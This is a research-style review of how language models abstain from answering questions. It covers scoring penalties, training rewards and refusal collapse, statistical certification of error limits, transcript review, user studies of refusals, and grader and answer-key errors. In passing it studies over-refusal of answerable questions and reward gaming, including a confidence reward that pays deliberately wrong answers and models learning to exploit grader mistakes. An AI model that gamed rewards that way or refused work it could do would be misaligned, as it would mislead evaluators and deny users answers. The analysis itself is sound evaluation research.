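However, the models exceeded the error limits. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A score is negative exactly when selective risk exceeds $1/(1+L)$, so more than 25% of each model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9.

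At a penalty of 1, all the scores were positive. The next table gives right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, with and without the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and refuses if the answers disagree.

| Model | Nothing added | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
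| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but for three of the four, the check alone did at least as well, even without the penalty stated. Combining the two worked best for all four. The check also improved the scores at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where refusing is pointless, the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

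The negative scores don't show why the models answered too often. A model may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may estimate that chance well but ignore the stated penalty. An evaluator can distinguish the two by asking the model for its confidence in each answer. A model that answers at 60% confidence when the rule requires 90% is ignoring the rule. If the answers it gives at 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, it is overconfident.

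Zong and colleagues found signs that GPT-5 mini does not calculate what a penalty implies. They announced extreme payoffs on PopQA and compared them with the usual ones, shown in the first row. The second column gives the confidence above which answering would be worthwhile.

| Right / wrong / refusal | Answering pays above | Would-be errors intercepted | Right answers kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
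| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. These shares imply that the model still answered about 69% of the questions, when it should have answered only those it was almost certain about. Raising the payoff for a refusal to 40 had a large effect. No answer could earn more than 1, so the model should have refused every question, but it still answered about 43% of them. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number hardly changed the model's behavior, which is correct because the best choice stays the same.

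The wording may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. A model can read a credit of 75% directly as a confidence threshold, but has to calculate the threshold from a penalty of 100. However, Kalai and colleagues also tried stating penalties in a small comparison and got similar scores. Models also differ in how they respond to announced payoffs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B responded only weakly, and I-CALM's list of principles affected them more.

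### Changing the reward during training

A developer can also try to set the level of caution during training. TruthRL normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also tried refusal rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, leaving the other two rewards unchanged. If refusing earns 0.5, a model maximizes its reward by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. That threshold falls to 50% if refusing earns 0 and to 25% if it earns −0.5, so coverage should rise from left to right in each row.

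| Model and questions | Refusal earns 0.5 | Refusal earns 0 | Refusal earns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 47.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 23.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 46.4% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 19.0% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 76.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 75.5% | 77.5% | 74.2% |
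| Llama, PopQA | 45.5% | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 92.4% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. Between the first column and the last, it rose in five settings and fell in four. In the ninth setting, Llama answered 7.3 points fewer PopQA questions when refusing earned less, the opposite of the intended effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. A refusal reward of 0.5 implies an error limit of 25%, but all three models exceeded it on both Natural Questions and PopQA.

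Terven and colleagues tried to train a model to respond to a threshold in the prompt. During training, both the prompt and the reward used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. When they raised the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by only 2.03 points. It fell by 2.23 points in a comparison model trained on the same prompts with a fixed reward, so there is no sign that tying the reward to the requested threshold added any control. Across both settings, 22.1% of the first model's answers were wrong. Because it answered nearly as many questions at 0.85 as at 0.65, it is very unlikely to have met the 15% error limit that a threshold of 0.85 implies.

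### Why training can lose the setting

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, propose an explanation based on how reinforcement learning adjusts a model. Suppose the model answers a question with probability $P$, and let $v = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ be the log-odds of answering. If the model had a separate $v$ for each question, training would change it at the rate

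$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

Here $m$ is the average score from answering, which is positive if the model knows the answer well enough. The second term comes from a penalty that developers add to keep a model close to its starting version. The penalty has strength $\beta$, and $v_0$ is the starting log-odds.

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that almost always refuses almost never answers, so it can't learn that answering would earn more reward. The same factor also shrinks the second term's pull back toward the model's starting behavior. The penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that started out answering 88% of questions, it is $\beta\ln(1/0.12)$, or about $2.1\beta$, and $\beta$ is typically between 0.001 and 0.05.

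Che and colleagues show that a model can stop answering even questions it knows when answering every training question would lose points on average and the questions share the parameters that control refusal. Training on the hard questions then lowers the probability of answering every question, including the easy ones. With a separate $v$ for each question, the model would learn to refuse only the hard ones.

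The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mix of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. For 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the drop. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter version, the model almost stopped answering for roughly 6,000 steps and then started again.

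GRPO, a common training method, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. It samples several responses to the same question and scores each one by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are refusals worth 0 and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer counts as $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would count as +2.65. When answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1 and learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

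The same arithmetic applies to any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as refusals and wrong answers. The refusal reward can matter only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals. TruthRL uses GRPO, so this could explain why three different rewards produced such similar coverage.

The collapse is a weaker explanation for TruthRL's narrow range. Zhang and colleagues cite it as the cause, but a collapsed model would refuse nearly everything, and their TruthRL models answered between 19% and 92% of the questions. Che and colleagues say that TruthRL need not collapse, because its training questions may not be hard enough for a model that answers everything to lose points. Their test also forced the model to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse, and they have not tested refusals in free text.

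Terven and colleagues point out a related problem for models that answer too often. In their scoring, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.35 to 0.15 and for a wrong one from −0.65 to −0.85. If every response in a group is an answer, all the rewards fall by 0.2, and subtracting the group's average cancels the drop. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't train the model to be more cautious until a group happens to include a refusal.

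Che and colleagues suggest training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only when the system is in use. They reward the report with $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On its own, this reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while one that always answers wrong on purpose and reports 0% confidence earns 1. Adding a large enough bonus for right answers removes this incentive.

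With this training, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in its single run. A probe supplied the confidence, so it is unclear whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words. As with Zhang and colleagues' accuracy training, a threshold sets the coverage.

### How many answers certify an error limit?

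A threshold that kept errors within a 10% limit on past questions might have done so by luck. To rule this out at a stated confidence level, an evaluator fixes the threshold, runs the system on new questions with known answers (a calibration set), and counts the errors among the answers the system gives.

The simplest case is a run with no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of getting $n$ independent answers all right would be $0.9^n$, which is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29. A system with an error rate of 10% or more would pass a test of 29 answers less than 5% of the time, so 29 right answers in a row support an upper limit of 10% on the error rate at 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, 299 right answers in a row are needed, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

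If some answers are wrong, the evaluator instead calculates the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer. The table shows how many answers the evaluator needs for 95% confidence.

| Errors seen | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These counts refer to answers rather than questions, so a system that answers 20% of questions needs about 1,500 questions to produce 299 answers. All 299 must be right to certify an error limit of 1%. The two right answers from Terven and colleagues' filter at the strict threshold rule out only error rates above about 78%.

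The evaluator also has to choose the threshold before looking at the calibration set. Trying 20 thresholds on the same questions and keeping one that passes raises the chance that it passed by luck. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the 5% equally among the thresholds, so that each must pass at 99.75% confidence. Meeting a 10% error limit then takes 57 answers without an error instead of 29. Zong and colleagues describe a rule of this kind for I-CALM's stated confidence.

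A certificate covers the average error rate over questions like those in the calibration set, not the risk for each answer. Suppose a system gives 80 answers about history with 2 errors and 20 about medicine with 8 errors. Its overall error rate is 10%, but a patient who relies on one of the medical answers faces a 40% risk of error. An operator who needs a limit on medical errors has to certify it on medical questions. The answers must also be independent, so answers to ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten separate answers.

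### Certifying two limits at once

Wagner tested whether his rule, which has separate thresholds for confidence and answerability, could meet two limits at once. The system was allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. Each limit had to hold with 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% confidence that both hold.

The rule met both limits for the two largest of his five models. The table shows the share of correct answers that each certified rule kept on another set of test questions.

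| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 31% | Not certified |
| Answerability threshold only | 44% | 35% |
| Learned combination of both scores | 81% | Not certified |
| Two separate thresholds | 75% | 47% |

The paper's text says that only the two-threshold rule was certified for the 14B model, but its results also mark the answerability threshold as certified. The Llama test was tiny, with only 16 right answers to keep. Using both scores kept 12 of them (75%), while confidence alone kept 5 (31%). The learned combination kept 13, but Wagner prefers separate thresholds because it is clear which kind of mistake each one controls.

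Neither limit restricts selective risk, the share of the system's answers that are errors. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right, so 150 such questions would yield 63 right answers and 87 wrong ones. Suppose the system kept 75% of the right answers but reached both limits on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. It would give about 47 right answers, 44 wrong answers and 22 or 23 answers to unanswerable questions. About 58% of its answers would be errors, even though both certificates would hold.

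A limit of 50% on the wrong answers is loose, but Wagner could not certify a stricter one for any model. One reason is that each calibration set had only 18 to 22 answerable questions that the model would get wrong. With 20 such questions, Wagner could certify the 50% limit only if the system answered at most 5 of them. Even if it answered none, the lowest limit Wagner could certify would be about 14%.

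Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions for each model to see how much the division affected the result. Llama met both limits in 68 of them and Gemma 2 2B in 18. In the divisions where a model passed, it never broke the limit for unanswerable questions when run on the test questions, and it broke the other limit at most 5.6% of the time. The certificates were therefore about as reliable as stated, but an operator using Llama would have failed to get one about a third of the time.

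Wagner also certified a limit of 15% on how often the system answers questions with false premises, using the Reddit questions from CREPE. Llama answered none of the 77 false-premise questions in the calibration set, which would support a limit as low as 3.8%. On the test set, it answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%. That is within the 15% limit he had set in advance but about twice the 3.8% limit, so he advises quoting the limit chosen beforehand.

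## What can transcripts, expert review and user studies add to scores?

Two systems can meet the same error limit at the same coverage and still give users very different refusals. One asks for the detail it needs, while the other says only that it can't answer. A grader labels both replies "refused". Evaluators have to read the replies to see the difference, and study the users who receive them to find out whether it matters.

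Reading transcripts can also show why a system refused. Fischer and colleagues' assistant often refused even when the right paper was in its collection, perhaps because it failed to find the paper or was too cautious. A developer would fix the search in the first case and the instructions in the second. A transcript that records the system's searches, the passages it opened and its reply would usually show which fix is needed. In *EarthRecord*, the refusal rate alone would not have shown that Astra usually gave up without viewing an image.

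A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of its actions. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models sometimes wrote down doubts but still gave a definite answer.

### How to review replies

People who browse transcripts tend to remember the strangest ones, so reviewers should sample at random from every outcome: right answers, wrong answers, refusals that prevented an error, and over-refusals. In the example with 100 questions, they might read eight replies from each group. That covers all 8 over-refusals but only 8 of the 52 right answers, so the reviewers have to weight their findings by group size before they generalize.

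Suppose they look for replies that leave the user with no useful next step. They find 1 among the eight right answers, 2 among the wrong answers, 6 among the refusals that prevented an error and 4 among the over-refusals. That is 13 of 32 replies, or 41%. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$52\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + 18\cdot\tfrac{2}{8} + 22\cdot\tfrac{6}{8} + 8\cdot\tfrac{4}{8} = 31.5,$$

or about 32 of the 100 replies. Even this is rough, since 6 out of 8 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

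Reviewers shouldn't know which system wrote a reply. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* describes a study in which journalists from 22 organizations judged anonymized answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. Removing the name may not hide which system wrote a refusal, because a system that always declines in the same words is easy to recognize. It also helps to have reviewers judge a refusal's wording before they see the answer the system gives when forced to respond, because a refusal looks wiser to someone who knows that it prevented an error.

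The reviewers also need coding rules that define each label and explain how to treat borderline cases. They should write these rules before the main review and test them on replies that they won't use again. Otherwise, their expectations can gradually influence the labels. For refusals, the rules should cover four questions.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Why did the system refuse? | Searches, retrieved text, confidence score |
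| Is the reason it gave true? | The same record, compared with the reply |
| Can the user proceed? | Whether the reply names the missing fact, gives the part that the sources support, or says where to look |
| What did the label miss? | Anything else in the reply, such as a guess after the refusal |

The last question would have helped in Fischer and colleagues' test with invented papers, where the scorer accepted 13 refusals that also cited a real paper.

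Two or more reviewers should label the same replies independently and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Suppose two reviewers label 40 refusals. Both call 34 of them unhelpful and 2 helpful, and they disagree on the other 4, two in each direction. They agree on 90%, which sounds high. But each reviewer calls 90% of the refusals unhelpful, so two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

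$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers agreed on only two of the six refusals that at least one of them labeled helpful. The rules for that label need more work before anyone reports how many refusals are helpful.

Reviewers who publish examples should include typical replies alongside the failures and explain how they chose the examples. A striking failure shows that a system can fail that way, but not how often it does.

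Evaluators should also say who judged the responses. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 chatbot responses about the news as "expert-judged". According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company graded them with its own AI model, which it built with input from experts. That may work well, but it is different from having experts read every response. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If so, reviewers who don't check the facts may judge those answers least accurately.

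### Two refusals under review

The dog owner from *AbstentionBench* asked for a dose without giving the dog's weight. A chatbot might reply, "I'm unable to answer that question." *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this wording for refusals without a reason.

A grader would mark the refusal as correct. A reviewer would add that the question leaves out the dog's weight, that the reply doesn't say so, and that the owner can't tell what to do next. Asking for the weight would earn the same score, and the chatbot could work out the dose once the owner replied. The opposite mistake is to answer when a fact is missing. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, found that Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines what return it has to file and when.

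The other case is a refusal that gives a false reason. The refusal rule in Cao's L2R rejected the question "What's one thing that only human beings can do?" because the closest entry's confidence was too low. Suppose L2R had told the user that it found conflicting information, one of two reasons that Nahar and colleagues attached to refusals. A reviewer with the log could see that this was false, because the rule never compares entries.

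The other reason in the study, insufficient relevant information, would also have been misleading, because L2R had found a relevant entry but assigned it too little confidence. An operator who believed either reason might search for a contradiction or add more entries, when the useful step would be to check the entry L2R had found.

Many refusals depend on the model's own judgment, which leaves no calculation to inspect, but a reviewer can still test the stated reason. If that reason is a missing fact or a conflict between two documents, the reviewer can supply the fact or remove one of the documents, then ask again. If the system still refuses, the refusal probably had another cause, at least in part.

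### Fact-checkers and the same 22 questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used professional reviewers on a larger scale in 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions, described in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team labeled the responses by hand and published its questions and benchmark answers with the results.

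It judged the responses on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot expresses uncertainty, cites good sources and admits its limits.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
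- **Civic responsibility:** whether the answer is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation.

None of these is a refusal rate, but transparency and timeliness both give a chatbot credit for recognizing what it may not know.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. Recurring faults included presenting old information as current, citing sources inconsistently, and applying the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. One model abandoned a coherent answer.

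TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of their errors. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, a rate that had changed in June 2025.

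Reviewers can find the cause of an error that a score would record only as a wrong answer. Asked on August 4 how many migrants arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total as of August 1. The subtraction was correct, but the result included people who arrived on August 1. Gemini also failed to quote the official figure.

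If all five chatbots answered every question on all 70 days, the test produced 7,700 responses. That is plenty for finding answers that change from day to day. But the responses cover only 22 questions, all chosen by Full Fact, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. The results may also depend on how testers access a chatbot. In an earlier trial, Full Fact used the models' programming interfaces and noted that it couldn't tell which versions people get in the apps.

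Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, told reporters that the main problem was tone, because the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. This is a problem only if people respond differently to answers that express doubt.

### How people respond to doubt

According to Nahar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by various phrases.

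| Words before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then amount to a difference of just four judgments, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

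"I'm not sure" was also a very common way for chat models to express doubt in that study. A response that begins this way and then gives an answer may count toward coverage, but people treated it almost like a refusal. Counting hedged answers as answers could therefore overstate how much of the output people will use.

Less reliance is an improvement only if people stop relying on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment that could check this because it recorded both reliance and the accuracy of participants' final answers. Participants answered factual questions with two possible answers after reading a response from a fictional model that was right half the time. They didn't know how accurate the model was and got no feedback. The experiment varied whether the responses included explanations, sources and inconsistencies.

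If people follow a share $a$ of Theta's right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, and otherwise choose the opposite answer, their own accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Someone who follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones is right 55% of the time. If Theta hedged every answer and both shares fell by 30 points, their accuracy would stay at 55%. If hedging lowered only the share of wrong answers they followed, from 80% to 50%, their accuracy would rise to 70%. Expressions of doubt help here only when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, just as a good confidence score should tend to be lower on wrong answers.

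### Will people reject a system that refuses?

Developers may worry that users will abandon a system that often refuses, however well it chooses what to refuse. Nahar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. They recruited 599 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read 18 questions from TruthfulQA with prepared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had checked some of the answers and asked the models to make others false.

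One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals, given with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and also rated the answers' accuracy. The averages below are approximate and can be calculated from the published results.

| Reply | Perceived accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| False answer | 3.1 | 3.0 |
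| Refusal | Not rated | 1.4 |

People were much more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Nahar and colleagues argue that participants weren't simply mistaking false answers for true ones, because they rated the false ones as less accurate. But the false answers' accuracy rating of 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants evidently thought many of them were at least partly right. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false over a refusal.

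People's preferences between responses matter for training because developers use them to adjust their models. Nahar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and compares a wrong answer, "State College", with an admission that the model isn't confident enough to answer. If raters prefer the guess, training can teach the model to guess, adding to the pressure from benchmarks that reward only right answers.

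Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare.

| Refusals in 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the system refused. Another possible cause is repetition, because participants who saw four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. Reasons specific to each question might work better when the system refuses repeatedly.

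Satisfaction rose even though the researchers assigned these reasons themselves, without any search for information. It also didn't depend on which of the two reasons people read. User ratings therefore can't replace checking whether the stated reason is true.

Participants' dislike of individual refusals hardly affected their ratings of the rest of the session. Average satisfaction was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. If two of 18 replies rated 3.38 were replaced by refusals rated 1.91, that alone would lower the average by 0.16, the whole difference that the paper reports. After all 18 replies, participants also rated the system's competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and similar qualities. These ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions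 as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one.

Refusing didn't make participants trust the system more, however. They rated its answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. Participants with a strong preference for definite answers reacted more negatively than average, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a developer who made the system answer more often to please them would show its errors to the people least able to spot them.

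The evidence therefore counts against the worry when refusals are occasional, but it covers only refusal rates up to 22%, and GPT-5-mini refused 63% of SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' test. Nahar and colleagues' participants were also paid to finish a session of about 17 minutes, on questions they hadn't chosen, with no rival chatbot to switch to. With about 120 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point in the overall ratings. It can't show whether people would keep using a system that refused half of their own questions.

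The study also measured what people liked without anyone having to act on an answer, so it could not show whether answers that satisfied people would lead to bad decisions. In another experiment that Nahar and colleagues cite, an AI persona made up answers to unanswerable questions in 52% of cases, and people accepted the false answer in more than half of those.

A study of decisions would need to measure how often people resolve refused questions on their own. In the example with 100 questions, suppose people act on every answer they get. The system that always answers leads to 60 right decisions. The cautious version leads to 52, plus however many of the 30 refused questions people resolve themselves, so it does better if they resolve more than 8 of the 30, or 27%. A refusal that names the missing fact or points to a good source could raise that share, and one that gives a false reason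 could lower it. An experiment could test this by letting people look things up after a refusal and scoring their final decisions.

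## When does a measured improvement mislead?

If a developer changes a system, repeats the test and finds that selective risk has fallen from 7% to 5%, the system may have improved, but the drop could also come from a more lenient grader, easier questions or a lucky choice of threshold. Even a real improvement can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

### Errors made by the grader

The simplest way to grade a short answer is to check whether it matches the reference answer word for word. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects "San Francisco" if the reference answer is "San Francisco, California".

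These false rejections matter most among a system's most confident answers. A strict threshold lets through mostly such answers, so false rejections can make up much of the measured risk at low coverage. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) examined confident answers that exact matching had marked wrong, from a system that answers by picking out a phrase from a passage. In a sample of 100 such answers from TriviaQA, 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the reference phrase. In a similar sample from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, 34% were.

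Model graders accept different wordings but make mistakes of their own. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and the grader rejects 3% of the right answers and misses 10% of the wrong ones. The error rate it reports is

$$0.95\times 0.03 + 0.05\times 0.90 = 7.35\%.$$

Nearly two fifths of the reported errors are right answers marked wrong. If the developer halves the true error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls by only 30%, to 5.2%. A system that made no errors would still have a reported error rate of 3%.

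The grader can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a new version words its answers more plainly, the grader may reject only 1% of the correct ones. The reported error rate then falls from 7.35% to 5.45%, even though 5% of the answers are still wrong.

Zhang and colleagues checked five model graders against human labels on 100 responses each from the starting model, the model after accuracy training, and the model after TruthRL training. The table totals the results across all three, and its last column shows how far each grader's mistakes would move the measured accuracy.

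| Grader | Agreed with people, out of 300 | Marked right by mistake | Right answers rejected | Shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 286 | 8 | 6 | +0.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 283 | 11 | 4 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 278 | 8 | 14 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 277 | 21 | 1 | +6.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 273 | 1 | 25 | −8.0 |

All five model graders agreed with people on 91% to 95% of the responses, but Gemini's grades would give an accuracy almost 15 points higher than gpt-oss's for the same responses. If half of the responses were correct, gpt-oss marked one in six correct answers as wrong.

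Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss as the grader for their published results, so those results probably overstate every method's risk. But its mistakes lowered measured accuracy by the same 8 points at all three stages, so they should largely cancel when methods are compared. GPT-5.5 agreed with people slightly more often, but its mistakes raised the starting model's measured accuracy by 1 point and lowered the accuracy-trained model's by 5, so it would have understated the benefit of accuracy training by 6 points. A grader with steady errors can therefore be better for comparing systems than one with fewer errors. However, one hundred responses per stage are too few to be sure that gpt-oss's errors are steady, and accuracy training with a threshold beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points.

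An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. In the example, subtracting the 3% rate of false rejections from the reported 7.35% and dividing by 0.87 (1 minus the two mistake rates) recovers the true 5%. But estimating those rates takes many human labels. If the 3% came from checking 100 right answers, the true rate of false rejections could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the corrected error rate between zero and 7.5%.

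A measured improvement can also mislead when the same grader assigns rewards in training and scores the final test, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used one model for the rewards and another for the test, which helps unless the two graders share a weakness.

The grader should also not see information that could bias it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues gave the grader the label for whether the model should refuse, and warned it that the label might be unreliable. A grader that relied on the label would count too many refusals on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones, which would raise recall and precision. Hiding the label would remove this risk, though the grader would still misread some replies.

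### Hedged, partial and long answers

Some replies are hard to classify, even for a careful person. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) present a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with new grading instructions. To find hard cases, they ran the old grader ten times on each response, with a lot of randomness, and read the responses whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and replies that discussed the question without answering it.

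The new instructions give examples of how to grade replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The table paraphrases five of these examples.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check | Right |
| Malia | Wrong |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Refused |
| One of these three pairs, but I'm not sure which | Refused |
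| Possibly James, but check a current source | Wrong |

The second and third replies name the same child, but only the second counts as an error. A system could therefore lower its error rate by labeling its incomplete answers as incomplete. The labels would help readers, but the lower error rate wouldn't mean that the system had more knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty as refusals, and would probably count the first reply as one, so coverage means different things on the two benchmarks.

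Evaluators can report hedged and partly correct answers separately, so that readers can count them as correct or incorrect. This doesn't settle how much credit a partly correct answer should get.

Graders need a rule for how precise a numeric answer must be. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, and the grader marked 2,111,532 wrong as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the answer key listed 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues instead gave each numeric answer its own acceptable range, requiring exact answers for small counts and allowing a margin of about 1% or 5% for larger quantities. The new rule can be too generous, since the castle question asks for the exact number but any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 now counts as right.

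A system can reduce the share of its answers that contain errors just by writing less. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 23% for an answer with 5 claims. The error rate per claim is 5% in both cases, but a system can lower that rate by adding safe, obvious claims.

The evaluator can count errors per claim and check whether the answer includes the facts the user needed. But someone has to decide which facts those are, and one wrong drug dose can matter more than 19 correct claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, avoids the problem by using only short questions with a single answer. It leaves open whether improvements on such questions carry over to long answers.

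### Errors in the answer key

A perfect grader still gives wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. Haas and colleagues report how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score changed as they cleaned SimpleQA.

| Stage | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| After removing similar questions, respecting publishers' restrictions and balancing topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After removing or correcting non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
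| After removing numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After adding acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After removing questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

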